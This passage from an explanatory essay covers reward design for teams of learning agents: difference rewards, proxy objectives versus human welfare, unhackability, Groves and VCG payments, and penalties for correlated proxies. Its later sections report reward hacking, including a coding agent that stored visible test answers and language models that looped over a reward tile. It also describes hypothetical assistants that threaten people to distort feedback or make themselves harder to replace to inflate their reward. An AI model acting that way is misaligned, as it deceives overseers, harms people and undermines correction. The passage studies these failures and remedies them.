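It can also waste work by separating agents that might interfere even when their current proposals don't. Ilin and Richtárik therefore let the coordinator test combinations of proposals and accept the best one, which keeps the theorem's guarantee. If all three agents are at A and propose B, the coordinator would find that one or two moves give 16 and all three give 6. Testing every combination is practical only for small teams, so they also describe a greedy version that adds one proposal at a time.

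### Robots on a shared floor

Ilin and Richtárik tested the method on nine robots that had to reach their goals on a grid with walls. Three agents, all running the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-120B, each planned the routes of three robots. The loss was the total delivery time plus 100 for every collision and a further penalty for undelivered robots. A plan was safe if every robot arrived without a collision. Each method had 20 runs on each of two maps, except for the team without corrections, which had 10.

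| Method | Safe runs | Mean gap, maps 1 and 2 | Mean search time in seconds, maps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent planning all routes | 39 of 40 | 12.0, 19.5 | 613, 538 |
| Three such agents in parallel | 37 of 40 | 18.9, 21.6 | 326, 326 |
| Team, best colour | 40 of 40 | 5.9, 7.2 | 481, 482 |
| Team, best checked combination | 40 of 40 | 5.4, 12.8 | 340, 310 |
| Team, all changes merged unchecked | 39 of 40 | 5.0, 10.1 | 601, 424 |
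| Team without corrections | 2 of 20 | 313.1, 181.4 | 326, 178 |

Without corrections, agents had no information about the other agents' robots. They often found the shortest routes for their own robots and then stopped, although the routes collided. The coordinator's checks couldn't fix this familiar fault of local rewards, because a check can reject a bad proposal but doesn't show the agent which other route would be better.

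Merging every change without a check made the plan worse in 32 of 185 rounds on the first map and 37 of 148 on the second. These runs still ended well because the system kept the best plan it had seen. Conflicts were most common early. In the first round on the first map, 34 of 58 pairs of improving proposals gained less together than separately. Once a plan was safe, most rounds had at most one improving proposal, so few conflicts were possible.

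The experiment gives more evidence about corrections and checking than about colouring, because any two agents' robots could collide. The graph therefore joined all three agents, and colouring reduced to accepting one agent's change per round. In 79 of the 121 rounds that made progress on the first map, this discarded at least one other useful proposal. Testing combinations avoided much of this waste and cut search time by about 30 percent. Six of the final plans were traps like the one at A and C, where only a joint change by two agents would have helped, but all six were within 3 of the optimum.

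Ilin and Richtárik also combined the two maps into a building with two floors and six agents. Colouring could then accept one change per floor in each round, because robots on different floors never meet. The six agents' median search took 595 seconds, compared with 1,200 for a single agent planning all 18 routes. The six-agent figures came from pairing the earlier runs on the two maps, not from a new test of six agents working together.

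### Rewards that agents learn for themselves

All of these remedies need some coordination, such as a schedule, shared information or a coordinator that can evaluate G. Akella's *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (November 2025) tested whether agents could do without coordination by learning their own rewards. Three simulated agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. In the new method, DMARL-RSA, each agent had a small neural network that learned an extra reward from the agent's own observations. Akella compared it with IPPO, in which agents learn independently without the extra network, and MAPPO, in which a central critic sees the whole state during training.

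| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 ± 0.87 | 0.273 |
| IPPO | −23.19 ± 0.96 | 0.960 |
| DMARL-RSA | −24.20 ± 0.09 | 0.888 |

The learned rewards did not measurably outperform independent learning. Akella concludes more broadly that decentralised reward learning has fundamental limits and that central coordination is necessary.

The numbers only weakly support that conclusion. They come from one task and three random seeds, and it isn't clear what the 26-point gap measures. The task's own reward consists only of distance and collision penalties, so it can't be above zero. MAPPO's score of 1.92 must therefore include some of the bonuses that the study added for approaching and covering landmarks, although MAPPO covered the fewest. The paper also gives the gap between MAPPO and DMARL-RSA as 2.84 standard deviations, but the reported figures imply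 about 42.

The paper's theorem is much weaker than its conclusion. Under the theorem, an equilibrium does "not necessarily" correspond to the team's optimum, even with the best individual rewards. The same is true of the team reward, as the agents stuck at A and C show, so this limit isn't specific to decentralised rewards.

The proof sketch doesn't establish a stronger limit either. It omits the environment's reward, which the agents also receive and which depends on all their actions. It also assumes that the learned rewards can't depend on the other agents, although agents in this task observe each other's positions.

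Even if we accept both assumptions, they don't imply that local rewards can't produce coordination. In the three-site example, we could reward agent 1 only for visiting A, agent 2 only for B and agent 3 only for C. Each reward depends only on that agent's own choice, and the only equilibrium is the best plan. Someone has to know that plan to choose the rewards, so agents may well struggle to learn them without central information, but the sketch doesn't prove this.

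## Human welfare as the objective

So far G has come from the task, but a principal who wants agents to improve people's lives has no ready-made formula for that goal. The goal is human welfare, W, which is how well the people affected fare, whether or not anyone records it. But the agents learn from a recorded objective, Ĝ, computed from ratings, surveys, health records or sales.

W also needs a rule for combining different people's welfare. Suppose one option leaves three people at 5, 5 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and another leaves them at 9, 9 and 0. The second option has the higher total, 18 to 15, but the first is better for the worst-off person. No choice of agent rewards can settle which option is better, because a factored reward only passes on W's ranking. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same point about reward models, that merging several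 annotators' judgements into one reward is a social choice problem and every solution requires giving something up. We assume below that the principal has already chosen a rule.

### When a reward carries over from the record to welfare

An agent reward g_i that is factored with Ĝ is also factored with W exactly when Ĝ and W rank agent i's options the same way, including ties, whatever the other agents do. We call this the transfer rule.

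For any unilateral change by agent i, g_i and Ĝ move in the same direction because g_i is factored with Ĝ. So g_i moves in the same direction as W for a given change exactly when Ĝ does, and it does so for all unilateral changes exactly when Ĝ does.

The condition no longer depends on the reward. If Ĝ ranks an agent's options wrongly, so does every reward factored with Ĝ, including the team reward and the difference reward with any baseline.

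The rule is weaker than requiring Ĝ = W. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each have one errand, worth 1 and 2 respectively to the people the errands serve. If the record swaps the two values, it ranks the errands in the wrong order, but each agent still does best by running its own errand.

The three sites show how much error the rule allows. With recorded values of 10, 6 and 4, agent 3's difference reward ranks its options correctly as long as the record has the sites in the right order. If site C is really worth only 1, the record overstates its value fourfold, but the rule still holds because the order is the same.

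If C is really worth 7, the order is wrong. The error matters only when agents 1 and 2 are both at A, because otherwise agent 3 never has to choose between an uncovered B and an uncovered C. That placement is one of nine possible for agents 1 and 2, and a test that left it out would miss the error. The condition has to hold in every situation the agents can reach, including those they reach only after learning something new.

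As before, definite outcomes are not the whole story. Suppose C is really worth 1, agent 1 is always at A, and agent 2 is equally likely to be at A or B. Agent 3 adds 3 on average by going to B. Going to C adds 4 according to the record but only 1 in fact, so the agent goes to C. The transfer rule holds in each case separately, yet the agent makes the wrong choice on average, as it did with √G. To rule this out, the record needs the stricter form

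Ĝ(z) = w_i·W(z) + b_i(z_-i), with w_i > 0 constant.

The record must then get the relative sizes of an agent's effects right, as well as their order.

### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied a closely related question for a single learner. They compare policies, which give the probability of each action in each state, by their expected total reward. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected value of one function and lower that of the other, and unhackable otherwise. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable, a change of policy within the set that raises the proxy's expected value never lowers that of the true reward.

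Two kinds of pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Equivalent rewards rank all the policies in the same order, and a trivial reward gives every policy the same value. The main theorem says that there is often nothing else:

*In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it.*

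A set is open, roughly, if we can change any of a policy's action probabilities slightly and still be inside the set. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, so the theorem applies to it. (The paper's abstract says that one of the two rewards must be constant, which leaves out the equivalent case.)

In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. The proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. As long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the two rewards are unhackable, because the proxy omits only the kitchen, worth 1, and a reversal would need an error of at least 2.

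Now suppose the robot cleans each room with some probability. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, earns 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

The theorem follows from the fact that expected reward is linear:

1. For each state and action, work out how often a policy takes that action there on average, giving later visits less weight. The policy's value is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by its reward.
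2. Pick a policy inside the open set. Its neighbours with the same proxy value lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts, and those with the same true value lie on another.
3. If the two surfaces cross, they divide the neighbourhood into four parts. In one part the proxy is higher and the true reward is lower. The open set contains a policy there, so the rewards are hackable.
4. Unhackable rewards must therefore share the same surface and increase towards the same side of it. Because both values are linear, this carries over to every other policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

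If the robot cleans the attic 1 percentage point more often and the kitchen 2 points less often, the proxy reward rises by 0.01 but the true reward falls by 0.01.

On an open set, two linear values with the same ranking can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. Uncertainty about other agents required Ĝ to have a similar form.

Unhackability and factoredness are still different conditions:

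| | Factored | Unhackable |
|---|---|---|
| Changes compared | One agent's behaviour, with the others fixed | Any two policies in the set |
| What has to agree | Definite outcomes | Expected values |
| If one function ties | The other must tie too | The other may rise or fall |

A constant reward is unhackable with respect to any other reward, but it isn't factored unless the agent has no effect on G. The reward √G is factored with G, but the earlier gamble makes the pair hackable. A difference reward and G are hackable if the set includes policies for the whole team, because a joint change can raise G while lowering one agent's reward. If the other agents' policies are fixed and each agent acts once, the difference reward and G are equivalent.

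### Restricting what the agent can do

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any true reward, such a list has a proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent or trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in order along the line, in reverse order, or all equal, so a proxy can't partly agree with the true reward.

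The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Just before any ranking flips, some policies tie, and the reward at that point is the proxy. This shows that a proxy exists, but the construction starts from the true reward, so it doesn't help a principal who can't write down W.

Deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, also form a finite set if there are finitely many states and actions. But there may be little room to simplify the reward. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. For each of the 12, a simpler reward can give equal value to only one particular pair of policies, unless it makes all four equal.

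It is also easy to choose the wrong proxy. If the robot's three rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable for deterministic policies. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen.

Considering only policies that are close to the best, or only policies that take one main action in each state at least 99 percent of the time, doesn't help. Both sets contain open sets, so the theorem still applies. A learner that adjusts its action probabilities gradually, as policy-gradient methods do, also can't keep to a short list of fixed policies.

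A designer can instead remove the options for which the record is wrong. If agent 3 can't visit C, the record gives the exact difference between the agent's remaining options, A and B, wherever the other agents are. But the designer has to know that C is the problem, and the team loses whatever agent 3 could have contributed there.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't infer from hackability whether training will produce a beneficial or harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts excellent policies that have a low proxy reward and that training would be unlikely to find.

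*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if maximising it yields less true reward than the reference policy does. Agent 3 fails even this test when C is worth 1 and agent 2 is equally likely to be at A or B. Maximising the proxy takes it to C, where it adds 1, but choosing among the three sites at random would add 1.33 on average.

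### How long welfare takes to learn from

If W itself were available as a reward, it would be perfectly aligned, but an agent's effects on welfare are often delayed, spread over many people and mixed with the effects of everything else.

Consider an assistant that gives health advice to 1,000 of a town's 100,000 residents. It can recommend an exercise plan or a quick remedy. After a year, people who got the exercise plan are 0.02 points better off on a ten-point scale, or 20 points in total. Over the same year, each resident's score also changes for personal reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. Events such as a recession move everyone's score together, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

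For the whole town, the personal changes have a combined variance of 100,000. The shared events have a standard deviation of 5,000 points and therefore a variance of 25 million. By the two-standard-error rule, the assistant needs 8 × variance / (difference)² trials of each option when it tries them in separate years:

| Reward | Difference between options | Variance | Trials of each option |
|---|---|---|---|
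| Welfare of the whole town | 20 | 25,100,000 | 502,000 |
| The same, without shared events | 20 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Same-day ratings from the 1,000 users | 500 | 1,000 | 1 |

A baseline that removed the shared events would cut the number of trials by a factor of 250, but 2,000 trials of each option would still take 4,000 years in a single town. The assistant could instead give different advice to two random groups in the same year and compare only those groups. This would take one year but require about 20,000 people in each group, which is a large experiment for a single choice between two kinds of advice. In that year, an assistant that gives new advice every week would make 51 more choices, all affecting the same people.

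The last row shows why designers use quicker proxies. Suppose users rate the quick remedy half a point higher on the day they receive it. A single trial of each option is enough to see the difference, but the assistant learns to recommend the quick remedy, which leaves people worse off. The proxy is learnable because it measures same-day ratings instead of welfare, and the transfer rule no longer holds.

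Quick ratings would be an excellent reward if they ranked the options in the same order as welfare does. The principal could use the slow experiment to check this for one kind of advice and then train on the ratings. This takes much less work than measuring welfare after every decision, but the check covers only the situations in the experiment. A trained assistant may find new kinds of advice that raise ratings in ways nobody tested.

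Firms face the same choice between quick and late measures. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) describes a manager whose bonus depends heavily on short-term earnings and who therefore passes up profitable investments that pay off later. According to the theory, when an important task is hard to measure, incentives should often be weak for the measurable tasks too. For example, a teacher may do better work on a fixed salary than with a bonus for test scores. The fixed salary relies on the teacher having other reasons to teach well, whereas a learning program has only its reward.

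### The world without this agent

A difference reward based on welfare compares how people fare with how they would have fared without the agent. This comparison becomes unclear when the agent changes what people want. Suppose an assistant gradually changes its users' tastes and habits. By their original tastes, they would rate their present life 5 and life without the assistant 6, but by their new tastes, the ratings are 7 and 4.

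| Tastes used | With the agent | Without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| New | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Those people have in each world | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The choice between the rows is a choice about W, which the difference reward doesn't determine. But the second row has an additional fault because its baseline of 4 depends on what the agent did. The agent can raise its reward by ensuring that people would be unhappier without it, even if their present lives don't improve. A designer who estimates the baseline by switching the assistant off for a week would create this incentive. The baseline has to leave the agent out of the whole history, as with the gate, and after a few years nobody can observe what that history would have been.

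The baseline in the third row is valid because it doesn't depend on the agent. But this version of W also rises if the agent makes people easier to please.

People's reports cause a related problem, because an agent may be able to influence them directly. In a team, those reports may also train other agents. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, give an example with two pairs, each made up of a person and an AI assistant. There are two types of vaccine, and each person cares about them in different proportions. If a person gives weight θ to type 1, the pair's reward is

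θ × (number of type 1) + (1 − θ) × (number of type 2).

The assistants don't know θ and learn about it from what the people say. Each assistant then makes either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the person in the other pair withholds honest feedback, and that person's best response is to give in. The threat is worth making because it changes what the other assistant learns, and therefore which vaccines that assistant makes.

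Ward and colleagues propose that the assistants assume the two people want similar things. The other person's honest answer is then useful evidence, and an assistant that silences them loses it. In the example, this works if the assistants assume that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. We can see where this number comes from:

1. Making 50 of each type is always worth 50. Making 90 of type 1 is worth 90θ, which is better only if θ is above 5/9.
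2. If one person prefers type 1 and the other prefers type 2, one θ is above 1/2 and the other is below it.
3. If they also differ by less than 1/18, the higher one is below 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9, so 50 of each is better. The same argument applies to type 2.

An assistant that hears both people can therefore learn that it should make a mixture, which it could not have learned from its own partner's answer alone.

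The remedy has clear weaknesses: the two people may not want similar things, and a threat may be worth more than the information it destroys. Ward (2022) discusses these problems in a longer post with the same title. In a comment on that post, Rohin Shah objects that the benefit is temporary, because an assistant that has learned its reward has no further use for honest answers and can start manipulating. Ward agrees that this is a problem and is unsure whether to endorse the assumption.

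The post also includes a theorem that a person's behaviour reveals nothing about their wants if a manipulator can make them behave in any way it likes and its choice doesn't depend on what they want. Even if no manipulation happens, an observer who can't rule it out can't assume that the behaviour reflects what the person wants. In practice, manipulators have less control than this, so some information remains. The example uses assistants with different goals, but the problem can also arise with a single principal. If all the agents learn from the same people, an agent that distorts their feedback changes Ĝ for the whole team.

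### Paying agents that belong to someone else

If the agents belong to different owners, the reward has to be a payment, and the owners have costs and plans of their own.

Economists had found a form of the difference reward for this case long before the NASA work. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a firm whose head allocates resources among divisions on the basis of what their managers report. A manager who cares only about their own division may gain by lying. Groves's solution gives each manager

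(own division's profit) + (expected profit of everyone else) − (a constant).

The first two terms add up to the firm's expected profit, so managers do best by doing what is best for the firm, including reporting honestly. Ordinary profit sharing also has this property, but it exposes each manager to the other managers' later decisions. Under Groves's scheme, the payment depends on what the others report, not on how well they then perform. This makes the payment less noisy, although Groves did not discuss learning.

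Wolpert and colleagues noted in their 2003 paper on search algorithms that a wonderful life utility that replaces an agent's action with "no choice" is essentially a Groves payment. They tested it in a simulation where 100 people each chose three of four music formats and G was the sum of their happiness, calculated from a formula. Replacing the agent's action with "all formats" worked better than the Groves version. The two rewards are equally factored, so the difference in performance came from the choice of replacement action.

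The best-known scheme of this family is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the harm their presence does to the others. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, bidder 1 values item A at 6, bidder 2 values item B at 5, and bidder 3 values the pair at 9 but has no use for one item alone. The best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total value of 11. Without bidder 1, both items would go to bidder 3, and the others would get a total value of 9 instead of 5. Bidder 1 therefore pays the difference of 4 and keeps a gain of 2.

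This gain is 11 − 9 = 2, the total minus what it would have been without bidder 1. The VCG payment and the difference reward, which Garrido-Merchán calls the same formula, have the same form but slightly different baselines. VCG reallocates the items among the other bidders after bidder 1 leaves, whereas the usual difference reward keeps their behaviour fixed. Bidder 2 would then still have B, item A would go unused, and bidder 1's reward would be 11 − 5 = 6. Both baselines give the right incentives, but if the rewards are paid in real money, someone has to provide the extra 4 that the difference reward requires.

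*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out two guarantees for VCG. Nobody gains by misreporting their values, and if all values are non-negative, nobody who reports honestly loses by taking part. But the mechanism counts only the welfare of those who report, so it leaves out people who are affected by the outcome but don't take part.

### Why the payments don't add up

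Groves saw no reason for the payments to add up to a fixed share of the firm's profit, because they could be mere "success indicators". Training rewards don't have to either, for the same reason. If the payments are money, however, they must be funded, most obviously from what the team produces.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that when people can observe only a team's total output, no rule that always divides the whole output among the agents makes the efficient plan an equilibrium. The efficient plan is the one that maximises output minus the total cost of effort. Border (2004), in a set of lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the assumptions in full. There are at least two agents. Output rises smoothly with each agent's effort, with no increasing returns, and effort has a smooth cost that rises at a constant or increasing rate. The efficient plan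 requires some effort from everyone and leaves a positive surplus.

The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. At the efficient plan, one more unit of output costs any agent about as much effort as it is worth. So an agent who lets output fall by a small amount ε saves about ε in effort.
2. To prevent this, the agent's pay must fall by at least about ε.
3. Nobody can see who slacked, so the pay of all n agents must fall by that much, or about nε in total.
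4. But if the agents always share the whole output, their total pay falls by only ε. With two or more agents, this is a contradiction.

Suppose there are three agents, each unit of effort adds 1 to output, and effort a costs an agent a²/2. The efficient effort is 1 per agent, which gives an output of 3, a total effort cost of 1.5, and a surplus of 1.5. If the agents split the output equally, each gets only a third of what it adds, so it puts in an effort of 1/3. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to about 0.83.

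Efficient incentives require each agent to receive the full value of what it adds. We can do this by paying every agent the total output minus 2:

| Output | Pay per agent | Total pay | Left for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

The payments match the output only at the efficient plan. Under any other plan, someone outside the team has to take the surplus or cover the shortfall. Holmstrom argued that this is an important role for a principal, and that it gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships. The outsider in this example also gains 2 whenever output falls from 3 to 2, so the outsider should not be someone who can interfere with the work.

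Border describes a scheme that never costs the outsider anything. In our example, each agent gets 0.9 if output reaches 3 and nothing otherwise. An effort of 1 costs an agent 0.5, so each is willing to work as long as the others do. The outsider keeps 0.3 if the team reaches the target and all the output if it falls short. But doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because one agent working alone would need an effort of 3, at a cost of 4.5, to earn 0.9.

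Holmstrom's result is weaker when people can observe more than one total. According to the abstract of *Joint Production in Teams*, efficient schemes that share out the whole output almost always exist if the number of separately measured outputs is greater than the total number of dimensions of the agents' effort divided by n − 1, where n is the number of agents. For three agents with one kind of effort each, the threshold is 3/2, so two measured outputs are enough. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also cites work showing that teams can often get close to efficiency if small departures from the best plan make it easier to identify who cheated.

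## How these designs fail when the recorded objective is wrong

Wolpert and colleagues take the objective as "provided", and any reward factored with respect to a wrong objective inherits its mistakes. For difference rewards, we can work out exactly which errors in the recorded objective affect the agent's reward.

### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Let e(z) be the error in the record, so that Ĝ(z) = W(z) + e(z). If the baseline fixes agent i's action at c_i, the agent's difference reward is

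D_i(z) = Ĝ(z) − Ĝ(c_i, z_-i) = [W(z) − W(c_i, z_-i)] + [e(z) − e(c_i, z_-i)].

The first bracket is the difference reward that the principal would use if W were available. The second is the error in the reward, e(z) minus e at the baseline. Any part of e that agent i can't influence is the same in both terms and cancels. The rest remains in full, because the baseline doesn't change when the agent switches actions, so D_i changes by the change in W plus the change in e.

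Suppose each visit to site B does harm of 8 that nobody records, perhaps to people who live nearby. With agents 1 and 2 at A, agent 3's options are:

| Agent 3 visits | Ĝ | W | Difference reward | Difference reward based on W | Local reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 8 | 6 | −2 | 6 |
| C | 14 | 14 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When agent 3 moves from A to B, its difference reward rises from 0 to 6 and Ĝ rises from 10 to 16, but W falls from 10 to 8. The reward is too high by 8, the full amount of the hidden harm.

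The cancellation does help when another agent causes the harm. With agent 1 at A and agent 2 at B, Ĝ overstates W by 8 wherever agent 3 goes other than B. Agent 3's difference reward for visiting C is therefore 4, which is what the visit adds to W. But if the harm occurs only when two agents visit B together, either could prevent it by leaving, so both of their rewards are too high by 8.

The local reward would have kept agent 3 at A and avoided the harm, but by luck, since it favours A only because A has the highest recorded value. It also makes agent 3 miss C, which would have raised W to 14. If all three agents are learning, the difference reward eventually leads them to A, B and C, where W is 12, while under the local reward they all stay at A, where W is 10. The local reward gives the better final result only if the harm per visit is more than 10.

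Misalignment with Ĝ is poor protection in general. Suppose the record misjudges a share q of an agent's unilateral changes, and the agent's reward agrees with the record on a share p of them. Leaving ties aside, if the two kinds of mistake are independent, the reward agrees with W on a share

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

If q is 0.2, a fully factored reward agrees with W on 80 percent of changes, while a reward with p = 0.6 agrees on only 56 percent. A poorly aligned reward does better only if the record is wrong more than half the time, or if the reward's mistakes tend to fall where the record is wrong.

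### Clearer rewards bring the harm sooner

A more learnable reward is easier to score well on, as Tumer and Wolpert argue, so an agent will also find any exploitable error in it sooner.

In the earlier team of 100 agents, one of each agent's two actions adds 1 to the objective and the other subtracts 1. Suppose these values are recorded the wrong way round, so that the action that adds 1 to Ĝ subtracts 1 from W. The agents then need about 396 rounds to find the action that raises Ĝ if they receive the team reward, but two rounds if each agent's reward contains only its own term.

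While the agents choose at random, their effects on W average zero. Once they have learned, they lower W by 100 per round. With the clearer reward, the principal therefore loses about 39,400 over the 394 rounds in which the other team would still have been choosing at random. If the record had been right, the principal would have gained the same amount. Noise delays good changes as much as harmful ones, though the delay gives people more time to notice that something is wrong.

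### Baselines that the agent can lower

Even with a perfect record, a difference reward fails if the agent can lower its baseline, as the assistant that changed its users' tastes could. In general,

change in D_i = (change in Ĝ) − (change in the baseline),

so lowering the baseline by 1 pays as much as raising Ĝ by 1.

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 are at A, B and C. The operator estimates agent 3's baseline by switching it off for a day and recording what the others achieve. Now agent 3 takes over navigation for agent 2, so agent 2 can no longer find B without help. The extra work lowers Ĝ by 2 on normal days. On the day agent 3 is off, agent 2 follows agent 1 to A.

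| | Ĝ on normal days | Baseline | Agent 3's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 navigates for itself | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Agent 2 depends on agent 3 | 18 | 10 | 8 |

Agent 3 has doubled its reward by making the team worse and itself harder to replace.

Electricity customers face a similar incentive. Demand-response programmes pay them to use less power when supply is short, and measure the reduction from a baseline, the amount they would otherwise have used. Nobody can observe this amount directly. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) notes that customers may deliberately use more power than they need beforehand to inflate their baseline.

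California's grid operator, for example, sets a customer's baseline by averaging their use over ten similar days, then scaling that average up or down by at most 20 percent according to their use in the hours just before the event. In the model in *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (2017), customers gain more from an inflated baseline than the extra power costs them, so they raise their use by the full 20 percent. A customer who normally uses 10 units and cuts back to 8 would then have a baseline of 12 and get paid for saving 4 units instead of 2. The paper proposes a scheme in which customers report their own baselines and have nothing to gain from inflating them.

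Wolpert and Tumer dealt with this problem by defining an agent's effect set as everything its behaviour influences. A wonderful life utility is factored if its baseline fixes at least the whole effect set. In the navigation example, the baseline would have to fix agent 2's ability to find B as well as agent 3's route.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a variant of the baseline that leaves the agent out of the whole history. The variant instead assumes that the agent always followed a fixed default policy. Computing this baseline requires a good model of the world, but nothing the agent does later can change it.

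### What single agents do with a flawed reward

Most experiments on wrong objectives involve a single agent. They are still relevant to teams, because an agent whose teammates keep their behaviour fixed faces a single-agent problem.

In an influential early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. Some proxies gave the wrong weight to a goal, some replaced it with a different measure, and one measured the goal in only part of the road network. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by using larger neural networks.

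With five of the nine proxies, greater capability led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the true goal included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge cars onto the highway smoothly. Those with larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down, which raised the average speed but left the drivers on the ramp stuck.

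A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward didn't prevent this, and only one of the environments tested had a negative correlation. Pan and colleagues also tried to spot bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. One such detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 89 percent of the time on one traffic task but only 45 percent on the COVID task, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Every detector they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

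More capable agents don't always do worse. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores, but the gap didn't disappear, and searching longer for a solution didn't reliably reduce it. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

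Part of this gap may be ordinary failure, since an agent can try to make features work together and fail. Other cases were clearly exploits. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests.

Training on a flawed reward can also create a gap between the recorded and true rewards. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on small grid worlds with a recorded reward and a hidden true one. In one world, the agent collects points for crossing arrow tiles, but its intended task is to complete laps of a track. Before training, the models did badly on both measures. They then learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached a recorded reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0, although completing laps would have earned about 50.

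### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp. Among normal drivers, high speed was a good sign of smooth traffic, and this connection broke only when the agent did something unusual. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this idea to limit the damage. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero.

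To see what this guarantees, we can rescale the proxy reward P and the true reward T so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy.

1. We can write P = rT + √(1 − r²)·U, where U is the part of the proxy that has no correlation with T. U also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Under a new policy, the average of T is therefore (average of P − √(1 − r²) × average of U) / r.
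3. The average of U can be at most √χ². Here χ² is the average, under the base policy, of (ratio − 1)², and the ratio compares how often the new and old policies take a given action in a given state.

This gives the bound

gain in T ≥ [gain in P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r.

For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall. The bound doesn't cover policies that do things the base policy never does.

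Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward. They compared it with a penalty on how much the agent's choices differ in each state, which resembles the usual penalty in training language models. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on choices | Penalty on visits (√χ²) | Trained on true reward |
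|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the base policy. With the penalty on visits, policies improved on the base policy in all four tasks. The improvement was about 84 percent of the gain from training on the true reward in the traffic task, but only about 11 percent in the pandemic task. In the glucose task, a penalty on individual choices largely missed small changes in each dose that added up to blood-sugar levels far outside the normal range.

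These results assume that someone can pick the right penalty strength, and the experiments used the true reward to do so. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that this isn't possible in practice. Their method trains the agent against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and it chooses its settings by worst-case performance. In rescaled units, the guaranteed gain is

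r × (gain in P) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in P)²).

In the example with χ² = 1, this raises the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.8. With χ² = 4, the guarantee is still slightly negative. In their tests, the method had better worst-case results than the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. They also found that the earlier method had trained its estimate of the visit ratios too little, so its agents still entered situations that the base policy never reached.

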